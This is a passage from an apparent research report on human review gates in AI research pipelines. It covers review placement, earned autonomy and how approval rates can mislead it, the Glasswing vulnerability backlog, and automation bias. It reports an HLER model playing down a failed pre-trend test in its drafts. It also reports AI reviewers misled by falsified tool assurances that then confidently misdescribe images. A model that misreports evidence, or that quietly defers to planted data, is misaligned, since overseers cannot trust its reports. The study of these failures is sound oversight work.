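- The author had asked for a flag on any group of attempts with unusually low coverage, and the flag could not work. All 143 missing or unreadable steps were in long attempts. But long attempts supplied 1,197 of the 1,225 steps, so their coverage of 88.1% was bound to be close to the overall rate. Zhang warns readers not to take the absence of a flag as a sign of balanced coverage.

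The exception weakened the threshold. Zhang concedes that "a threshold that is reinterpreted when it binds is not a threshold". The threshold was poorly made from the start, because it came from the instructions for the run and conflicted with the study's own rules. A later version of the paper says the conflict explains the exception but does not turn the failure into a pass. The results may also be biased, because the missing steps came late in long attempts and were probably harder than average.

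If the gate had stayed shut, Zhang would have had to set aside 1,082 replayed steps. More computing would hardly have helped, because an earlier attempt to retry 101 failed steps had completed only one. The exception seems reasonable on these facts, but the person who would publish the results also granted it, and both reviews took place inside the project. A definition of "complete" written before the run would have avoided the dispute.

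Zhang published the failed threshold along with the results because readers who saw only the label "partial coverage" would know that some data were missing, but not that the pipeline had stopped and a person had decided to continue.

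## Where reviews are placed and what they cost

A research pipeline can pause for human review before the experiments, after them, at every stage, or only when the software's confidence is low. Each review takes time to read, and a badly placed one can miss the problem it was meant to catch. Two experiments comparing such arrangements in research pipelines both support using a few reviews at important points, but their headline figures make the evidence look stronger than it is.

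### Seven levels of human involvement

Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw on ten machine-learning topics at seven levels of human involvement, from no review to approval of all 23 stages. A paper again counted as accepted if its quality score was at least 5 out of 10. The published acceptance rates leave out invalid runs, most of which had no usable measurements, so the last column of the table counts accepted papers out of all ten topics.

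| Mode | Where people step in | Reviews | Valid runs | Mean score | Accepted, share of valid runs | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
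| CoPilot | All six Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment points | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | The end of each phase | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted reviews beat both full automation and constant approval. But comparing CoPilot's 87.5% with Step-by-Step's 50% exaggerates CoPilot's lead, because CoPilot's figure leaves out two topics that Step-by-Step's includes. Over all ten topics, CoPilot had seven accepted papers, Step-by-Step five and Full-Auto two. If the modes were equally good, a gap at least as wide as seven to five would occur by chance about 65% of the time, and one at least as wide as seven to two about 7% of the time.

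CoPilot and Step-by-Step differ more clearly in their mean scores. Every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have received all of CoPilot's guidance plus 17 further interventions, mostly simple approvals. Liu and colleagues think approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but it isn't obvious why a simple approval would make a paper worse.

Scripts supplied the interventions in the comparison and no people took part, so the results cannot show whether frequent reviews wear people out. The scripts could also catch only problems that their writers had foreseen. On T10, the topic with the eight identical zeros, the script included an instruction to check that the system's strategies gave different results, but a real reviewer would have had to think of that check.

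The number of reviews is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues report 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the paper's text, but 6 and 23 in its table. CoPilot could also pause at other points when the software's confidence was low, which may explain part of the difference, but they do not reconcile the figures. The two sets would give very different estimates of how many reviews it takes to gain one accepted paper.

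Some of the improvement in scores is also possible without reviewers. When Liu and colleagues kept the best of three automatic attempts at each topic, as in their test of the numeric check, the mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62. That is above Step-by-Step's 5.19, but only three papers scored 5 or more, and keeping the highest-scoring attempt inflates the mean. Each run costs $3 to $15 in model usage, so two extra attempts cost at most $30.

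### Early and late reviews

The Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment modes each include three of CoPilot's six reviews. Early guidance mostly made the research plans more realistic. On topic T02, it cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But even with a sensible plan, the pipeline could still overstate its results later, and only three papers were accepted.

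Late guidance made the conclusions fit the measurements and narrowed claims that went too far. It produced some of the best individual papers, but only six of the ten runs were valid. Liu and colleagues correctly explain that a late review cannot create evidence that the experiments failed to produce, but Full-Auto also had no early guidance and had eight valid runs. The difference of two is probably due to chance, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from other differences of that size in the table.

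Gate-Only had as many reviews as either half of CoPilot, but they came both before and after the experiments. Five of its papers were accepted, compared with three for each half of CoPilot. The margin is small, but the result makes sense because a bad design arises before the experiments and an exaggerated conclusion arises after them.

A larger test on 25 topics scored only the experiments and their analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1. CoPilot scored 0.648 overall and Full-Auto scored 0.596. Most of the gain came from the score for analyzing results, which rose from 0.442 to 0.523. The score for running the code hardly changed, at 0.578 and 0.562.

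A review triggered by claim scores necessarily comes late, because the pipeline has to write a claim before it can score it. At that point, a reviewer can stop a bad paper or tone down an exaggerated sentence. But if the experiment could not answer the question, the reviewer can only usefully abandon the paper or pay for another experiment. A team that relies on claim scores therefore still needs someone to review the design before the experiments run.

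### Three human gates in economics research

The largest experiment with human approval steps in a research pipeline is an economics study, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026). It tested HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system in which a language model proposes questions, criticises designs and writes papers, while fixed code prepares the data and calculates the results. A person must approve the research question, then the strategy for identifying causal effects, and finally publication. The first two decisions come before the person can see the final estimates, so a welcome result can't influence them.

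Zhu and colleagues compared HLER with a version that had no human gates and let the model write the code for the data and the estimates. Both versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used the same prompts for the reasoning steps. The main experiment had 100 runs of each version, divided equally among four datasets, and another 80 runs tested these two differences separately. Three experts judged every run by majority vote, without knowing which version had produced it.

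| Outcome | HLER | No human gates or fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The causal design was credible | 65% | 31% |
| The text matched the results | 78% | 29% |
| The run counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The improvement was largest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. That dataset had only two search results in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Failures fell from 64% to 12% on UK Biobank, which had 18,601 results, and from 64% to 20%, the smallest improvement, on a Chinese retirement survey with 5,175. Models may need more supervision with data they have rarely seen in training, but the improvement did not shrink steadily as the datasets became better known.

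### Withheld papers counted as successes

The 16% depends heavily on how Zhu and colleagues defined failure. A run failed only if it advanced a paper with a critical defect. If the person at the gate refused to publish a paper because of a defect, the run counted as having contained the failure. The other version had nobody who could refuse, so all its defective papers counted as failures.

In 35 of the 100 HLER runs the causal design was not credible, but only 16 runs counted as failures. If the experts applied the definition of failure consistently, people at the gates must have withheld at least 19 papers. Counting every defective run, withheld or not, would change the comparison from 72 against 16 to 72 against at least 35.

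The HLER figure could be higher than 35, because some runs with a credible design may have failed on another criterion. In the other version, 63, 69 and 71 runs failed on the three criteria and 72 counted as failures, so the failures overlapped almost completely. If they overlapped as much in HLER, the total would be close to 35, and HLER would have roughly halved the number of defective runs. Refusals at the gates would account for the rest of the fall to 16.

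It is reasonable to credit HLER for withholding bad papers, since that is the purpose of a gate. But a person who refused every paper would have achieved a failure rate of zero, so a complete comparison would also count the sound papers that each version released and the sound papers that people wrongly withheld. The failure rate among published papers is also higher than 16%. If people withheld at least 19 papers, at most 81 were published, and 16 failures out of 81 is about 20%.

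The 80 additional runs show the effects of fixed code and human gates separately, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for the data | 20% | 35% |
| Model-written code for the data | 45% | 70% |

The experiment is better evidence for fixed code than for human review. In the right-hand column, where nobody could withhold a paper, failures fell from 14 of 20 runs (70%) to 7 (35%) with fixed code, so the definition of failure cannot explain the fall. If fixed code made no difference, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. Adding human gates to fixed code prevented only three more failures in 20 runs, and some or all of those three may have been refusals.

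Zhu and colleagues did not observe the people at the gates. They don't know how long anyone spent on a decision, what evidence people looked at, or whether another person would have decided differently. The results therefore cannot show how much of the benefit depended on careful reading.

One HLER study does show how a good refusal came about. It compared rural and urban residents in China to test whether a rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme, but a fixed statistical test showed that they were already diverging before it began. The model played this down in its early drafts, but it was rated as more serious in later rounds of model review, and the person at the last gate refused to publish.

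The fixed test found the flaw, but the pipeline kept writing and revising the paper until a person stopped it. If the person had rejected the paper earlier, that work would have been avoided. A rule that halted the pipeline whenever the test failed could also have prevented it, without waiting for someone to notice the failure.

### Dividing effort between gates and general supervision

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for how much of a person's effort should go to a gate at a particular stage, with the rest going to general supervision of the whole project:

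share of effort for the gate = (1/*A*) × ln(*χnA*/*Z*)

Here *n* is the number of candidate outputs the model produces at that stage, and *χ* is higher when those candidates are closer in quality. *A* is the productivity of effort at the gate, and *Z* is the productivity of general supervision. With invented values of *χ* = 2 and *A* = *Z* = 4, 58% of the effort should go to the gate when there are five candidates, and 75% when there are ten. Each doubling of *n* adds about 17 percentage points to the gate's share, until it reaches 100%.

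If *χnA* is no larger than *Z*, the formula gives zero or less, and the stage should be fully automated, with no gate of its own. This can happen when the model produces few candidates and general supervision works well. In this theory, the model's familiarity with the subject affects how many failures a gate prevents, but it does not appear in the formula and so does not affect how a person should divide their effort.

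The formula is useful mainly for showing what the decision depends on, because nobody has measured these quantities in a real pipeline. It also assumes that effort at a gate always reduces problems at the same rate, but a reviewer may be less productive on the fiftieth claim of the day than on the first.

### SmartPause and the loss of reviews

AutoResearchClaw can also trigger reviews automatically through SmartPause, which estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes with experience, and according to Liu and colleagues, SmartPause stops more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrules the system and lets stages with consistently high approval rates continue without a person.

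This saves time if people approve the work because it is good. But people also approve work they have not read properly, and SmartPause cannot distinguish the two. If reviewers never reject sound work, the share of outputs they overrule is the share that is defective multiplied by their catch rate. Very different combinations of defect rate and catch rate can therefore give almost the same share overruled, as these invented figures show.

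| Stage and reviewer | Defective outputs | Catch rate | Outputs overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable stage, careful reviewer | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Unreliable stage, careless reviewer | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Unreliable stage, careful reviewer | 20% | 90% | 18% |

If the software dropped reviews wherever people overruled fewer than 5% of outputs, it would drop the first two. The unreliable stage would then lose its review because the reviewer had been careless. With nobody checking that stage, few new objections would arise to bring the review back.

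SmartPause can also miss confident mistakes, because it relies on the system's own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause on its own, and scripted approvals could not have shown how its threshold responds to a careless reviewer.

There is a good argument for some version of this idea, often called earned or graduated autonomy. AI agents now take too many actions for a person to approve each one, and people who face constant requests start approving them without looking. In submissions to a US government consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic both described this approval fatigue as a weakness. Removing the reviews in which people almost never find a problem leaves them more attention for the others.

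Supporters of earned autonomy want a system to gain freedom as it performs reliably, but still ask for approval before risky or hard-to-undo actions. Asking for approval less often need not reduce supervision. In Anthropic's data on agents in use, experienced users appear to approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often.

The disagreement is about what counts as evidence of reliability. SmartPause uses people's approvals, which depend partly on how carefully they read. A team could instead use later audits or attempts to reproduce the results, which would reveal an unreliable stage even if its reviewer had approved everything. Earned autonomy seems reasonable when it is based on such checks, but risky when it is based on approval rates alone. Some gates should probably stay regardless of the record. In Paper Pilot, for example, the owner still decides on final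 release, whatever the approval history.

### Reading time

Suppose checking one claim takes 12 minutes. In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, of which the scorer flags 210, reviewing only the flagged claims takes 42 hours and reviewing all the claims takes 200 hours.

Reviewers find few additional defects in the extra 158 hours. The flagged claims include 170 of the 200 defects, so a reviewer who confirms all 170 spends about 15 minutes per defect. The 790 passed claims, which take up the extra hours, contain the other 30. A reviewer who catches 60% of those finds 18 and spends almost nine hours on each. If the passing scores lower the catch rate to 30%, each defect takes more than 17 hours. An obvious way for reviewers under that pressure to save time is to spend less than the allotted 12 minutes on each passed claim.

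The pipeline has no such limit. Zhu and colleagues report that an HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs $0.80 to $1.50 in model usage. One copy running for eight hours could finish about 20 papers. FabScore found an average of 48 numerical claims in each AI-written paper. If HLER's papers had a similar number and the scorer flagged 21% of them, each paper would have about ten flagged claims, which would take two hours to check.

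Reviewing a day's twenty papers would then take 40 hours, or a full day's work from five people, though producing them cost less than $30. With only four reviewers, the backlog would grow by eight hours of reading every day. To clear it, the team would have to hire more people, slow the pipeline down, set a more lenient stop boundary or let some work through unread.

### A backlog of 38,000 suspected software flaws

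Software security teams have already faced this choice. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms try to reproduce each suspected flaw, and confirmed ones go to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 37,966 |
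| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 28,000 findings had been neither reviewed nor sent to a maintainer. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of over 29,000 findings after six months, about 6,000 of them reviewed. At that pace of roughly 1,000 a month, the firms would need more than two years to clear the backlog, even if Claude found nothing new. In the 25 days after October 8, the total rose by almost 9,000, while the firms reviewed only a few hundred.

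Work after review can also be a bottleneck. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had reported, and Anthropic says that limited capacity has delayed many confirmed reports. Once a flaw is reported, maintainers still have to write the patch. A research pipeline could have the same problem if reviewers returned claims faster than anyone could repeat the experiments.

Critics of the project use a lower count of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that only 217 flaws had been fixed, a figure from the security company VulnCheck. That figure counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers only 7,349 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September, while total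 findings grew by 11,813. Anthropic's dashboard gained about 208 fixes over the same period. On either count, there were more than 50 new findings for every new fix.

Waiting also makes findings less useful. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck blames the increase on the delay, which gives other people more time to find the same flaw. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so it may have added many old duplicates at once. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

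A score could help reviewers read the most serious findings first, but only if it separates them from the rest. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. When nine findings in ten are rated that high, the rating hardly helps anyone decide what to read first.

Anthropic responded to the backlog partly by making human review optional. Its *OSS Scanner* sends reports straight from the model to maintainers who sign up for them. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, Anthropic had sent 63% without the outside firms' check, some through this kind of arrangement. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves.

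Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. In these early results, he rejected 76% of the 25 reports he had decided on, whereas the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed.

The two rates are not directly comparable. Curl is a single project, while the outside firms prioritize the most serious findings and count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Still, 19 false alarms from one project take up the time of the person who has to read them.

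Anthropic had a stronger reason to skip review than most research teams would, because holding back a report of a security flaw can leave people exposed to attack, whereas holding back a research claim usually delays a paper. Maintainers who join OSS Scanner also know that nobody has checked the reports. Readers of a research paper would need the same warning if its authors had let claims through unreviewed to clear a backlog.

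## Why reviewers over-trust a passing score

A reviewer with hundreds of passed claims to read will probably hurry, but people also miss defects behind a passing check when they have time to look. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay *Ironies of automation*. She pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

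Most of the main recent experiments showed people a suggested answer, such as a number or a diagnosis, and recorded whether they accepted it. Dissanayake and colleagues instead showed people the result of an automatic check, which is much closer to a passing claim score. None of these experiments used research claims, so their results apply to a review gate only by analogy.

### Code that passed its checks

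Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people who knew Python to each build six small functions with an AI coding agent. Participants could hand in a function only after it passed an automatic check. The instructions said that the check covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code was right.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the check fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, an error the check could not detect. For example, one billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

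People fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome (39%). Very few of them had simply accepted the pass.

| How far people got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started with code that passed the check | 71 |
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
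| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 without a targeted test |

The largest group went wrong early, when they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In the billing task, a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero, but even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed it. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

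People's confidence hardly differed between tasks where they caught the defect and tasks where they missed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the difference is presumably time spent fixing the code.

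Every task had an automatic check, so the study cannot show how much of this was due to the passing result. Some of the defects were hard, and the share people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Skill also mattered, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

### Attention and rare defects

People have limited attention, so it makes sense to focus it where mistakes are likely. When a scorer is reliable, its users gradually come to expect that passed claims are fine, and they start to rely on the score instead of checking the claims themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy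 varied. A better scorer could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the few defects it passes.

Attention may also fade quickly after a failed check. The programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

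A much larger experiment found no such effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. The first three were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

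The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they treated the last seven figures, which suggests that people did not quickly learn to trust or distrust the software. But three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind, whereas a reviewer at a gate might see thousands of correct passes over several months.

People also tend to miss rare things more often than common ones, a familiar problem in airport baggage screening. Neither experiment can show how strong this effect would be at a gate, because both used a far higher share of defects than a reviewer would meet there. Four of Beck and colleagues' seven figures were wrong, and a third of the programming tasks had a silent defect. In the hypothetical batch that a scorer with 85% recall had checked, only 30 of the 790 passed claims were defective, or about one in 26. If rarity does make defects harder to notice, reviewers would catch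 a smaller share of defects in passed claims than they did in these experiments.

### The effort of checking

Approving a claim usually takes one click, while rejecting it may require a written reason, a conversation with a colleague and another experiment. Beck and colleagues tested a small version of this difference by requiring half of the workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

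Those workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Because they rejected fewer correct ones, their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not they had good reason to. The experiment's accuracy score counts both mistakes equally, but at a review gate, approving a defective claim is worse because it can end up in the paper, whereas rejecting a sound one wastes some time.

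Half of the workers could also earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small and most workers could not expect to win it.

The workers' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid emissions figure.

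A deterministic check could remove most errors of the first two kinds before a person saw the claims. Most of the errors left in the passed claims would then be the kind people caught least often. A reviewer's record on ordinary errors may therefore not reliably predict how many of the errors missed by a good scorer that reviewer would find.

Harder material takes more effort to check. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people depend more on AI when a dataset has more variables. They add that mental fatigue can lead people searching through text or images to look only at what the software has highlighted. At a gate, that would mean reading only the flagged claims.

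### The first verdict as an anchor

Once people have seen an answer, they tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* is a study of this effect in pathology. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures how far a person moves from an independent estimate towards the software's:

reliance = |assisted − own| / (|assisted − software's| + |assisted − own|)

Suppose a reviewer would have rated the support for a claim at 0.40 on their own, but rates it at 0.82 after seeing a claim score of 0.96. The reliance is 0.42 / (0.14 + 0.42) = 0.75, meaning the reviewer moved three-quarters of the way to the score. Moving that far is sensible if the score is right. The pathology study counts a case as automation bias only if the person's independent estimate was on the correct side of a cut-off, but the software's prediction and the person's estimate after seeing it were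 both on the wrong side.

A first answer can also affect how people interpret the evidence they look up afterwards. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, both with suggested answers and no pass mark. In the first, 192 people were each given four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they chose an answer, discussed the question with a language model and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

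The discussion raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always agreeing with the model. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong (38%), and in 20 of those the model had argued for the right answer during the discussion. The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. Still, a reviewer at a gate is there to catch the model's mistakes, and always agreeing would have caught none.

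The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. After reading an AI answer, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems. The AI was again right 75% of the time.

On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the freelancers who earned $15 for each correct answer.

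Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer. In the image classifier example, finding 84.6% in the log could similarly make a reviewer more confident in the accuracy claim, although the log doesn't show that the test data was contaminated.

The questions were also hard, and online research might have misled people even if they had never seen the AI's answer. Ten other people did the research without AI and averaged 73%, compared with 73% and 74% in the two groups with it, so seeing the answer did not lower average accuracy. But the ten people's scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored lower than nearly all of the 106. This is roughly what would happen if most people who saw an AI answer adopted it, along with its mistakes, although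 ten people are too few to be sure.

### Shared responsibility

A reviewer may also check less because the software seems to have taken on part of the job. This explanation has the weakest evidence, which comes from interviews. One of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they had understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they ran the tests and accepted the code. Another said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort.

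A feeling of shared responsibility could explain those answers, but so could a lack of knowledge or a reasonable decision to save time. These experiments cannot separate the explanations because none of them varied who was responsible for the result. In a pipeline with a scorer, several model reviewers and two or three human authors, each person could easily assume that someone else had checked a claim properly.

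### People who reject correct advice

People sometimes trust software too little, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian before shooting it down in 1988.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most decisions, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye.

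| Outcome, as a share of trials | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Rejecting correct advice was far more common in both groups, but the table probably exaggerates the difference. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that they also kept trials in which the two matched. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy trials, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice before any were excluded, and the analysis includes 516.

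It therefore seems to include nearly every trial, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet. A cadet whose first answer was right and who then received correct advice had no reason to change it, but would count as having rejected the advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, then when advice contradicted them, they rejected about half of the correct advice and followed about a tenth of the wrong advice. These rough estimates suggest that the cadets stuck to their own answers too often.

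The difference between the two groups in following wrong advice is better supported. It remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. They think military training may explain it, but the experiment could not test that. The experiment also did not measure omission errors, such as overlooking a defect in a passed claim.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI matter as well as their training. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall.

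Ziadeh and Knoche found that the bias may be weaker among experts. Of the studies they surveyed, nine found evidence of automation bias and four did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three studies that did find it had also tested experts on their own tasks, and their evidence was much weaker. Most of the others used crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. (Their breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.)

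They suggest that crowd workers had little reason to check the software's advice. But experts also know more than crowd workers, and most of the studies that found bias used prediction tasks, which are harder, so the survey can't show whether knowledge, motivation or the task made the difference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists reading mammograms.

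### Which of these people a research reviewer resembles

| Experiment | Who did the checking | What they saw | Cases with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | A pass or fail from an automatic check | 2 in 3, half of them hidden |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | A suggested number | 4 in 7 |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 online participants, then 106 freelancers | A suggested answer | 1 in 4 |
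| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Advice, after giving their own answer | About half |

A scientist reviewing a claim in their own speciality is most like the experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey. They know the subject and have a reputation to protect, so they may resist a wrong score fairly well. When the claim is from another field, the same scientist is more like the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study, who had time and a search engine but no direct way to judge the answer.

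Reviewers probably trust the gate's score more than the participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment trusted their advice. Those participants answered before seeing any advice, whereas a reviewer who must sign off every claim usually sees the score first. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. The scorer is also right far more often than the advice in that experiment, and most of the errors it passes are hard to see. Programmers fixed 39% of silent defects and online workers caught 31% of rule-based errors. Those rates are probably better guides to how often reviewers will catch an error in a passed claim than the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice.

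When the scorer flags a claim, the bigger danger may be that reviewers trust it too little. Liu and Gao (2026) note in *Trusting the Tool* that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automated aids. In the hypothetical pipeline where only 2% of claims were defective, 49 of the scorer's 66 flags were false alarms. A reviewer who had dismissed dozens of false alarms might well dismiss a correct flag too, while still trusting every passing score.

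### Models as reviewers

A language model doesn't get bored or tired, so a team might use one instead of a person to review the passed claims. But models can also rely too heavily on a reassuring result. Liu and Gao tested this with models that look for security flaws in code, a task fairly similar to that of a reviewer who sees a pass or a flag.

Liu and Gao tested 11 model configurations from four companies on 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. They gave the models the code along with notes from an analysis program, some of which they had falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances, which described a safety check that the code lacked, or false alarms, which listed a check as missing when it was there. The models could have disproved either kind by reading the function.

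False assurances did more damage. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flaws in one set of vulnerable functions when the notes were accurate, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same lines. The detection rates of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each fell by 19 percentage points. Part of these drops may come from losing a hint, because the accurate notes often pointed to the flaw.

False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on the repaired functions, and DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. DeepSeek searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

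The model could usually have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During the audit, the assurances seem to have led it to stop looking. Fatigue can't explain that in a model, so rested human reviewers might do the same.

The pattern varied between models. In a second test on seven more models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards what they claimed by an average of 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. Kimi K2.6 was hardly affected by either, but mainly because it called almost every function vulnerable. Using it as a reviewer would therefore save people very little work.

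Roy and colleagues instead tested the influence of a false finding with no pass or flag attached. They gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, and each model first answered from the image alone. In one condition, the model then received a false finding from an analysis tool. In another, it received the same finding as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

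| Model | Gave up the right answer after the tool's finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's supposed finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 was rarely misled by the faulty tool because it mostly ignored it. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, although its accuracy without the tool was only 72% and a correct finding could have helped. Sonnet 5's figure overstates how well it resisted false findings, because in 7 of its 15 cases it never called the tool and so never saw the false finding.

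The experiment was small, and it can't show that the models deferred to the radiologist's authority. The radiologist's finding appeared directly in the conversation, while the model received the tool's finding as data, and only if it asked for it. Either difference could have affected the result. Telling a pipeline's model reviewer in plain words that an expert has already approved a claim would still be risky.

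The models' explanations gave almost no sign that their answers had changed. On one image, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal curve. After the false finding, it wrote that the curve was gone and that this agreed with the radiologist. A person who read only the second explanation would have no reason to question its confident description of the image.

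## Evidence from automated screening in medicine, literature reviews and government

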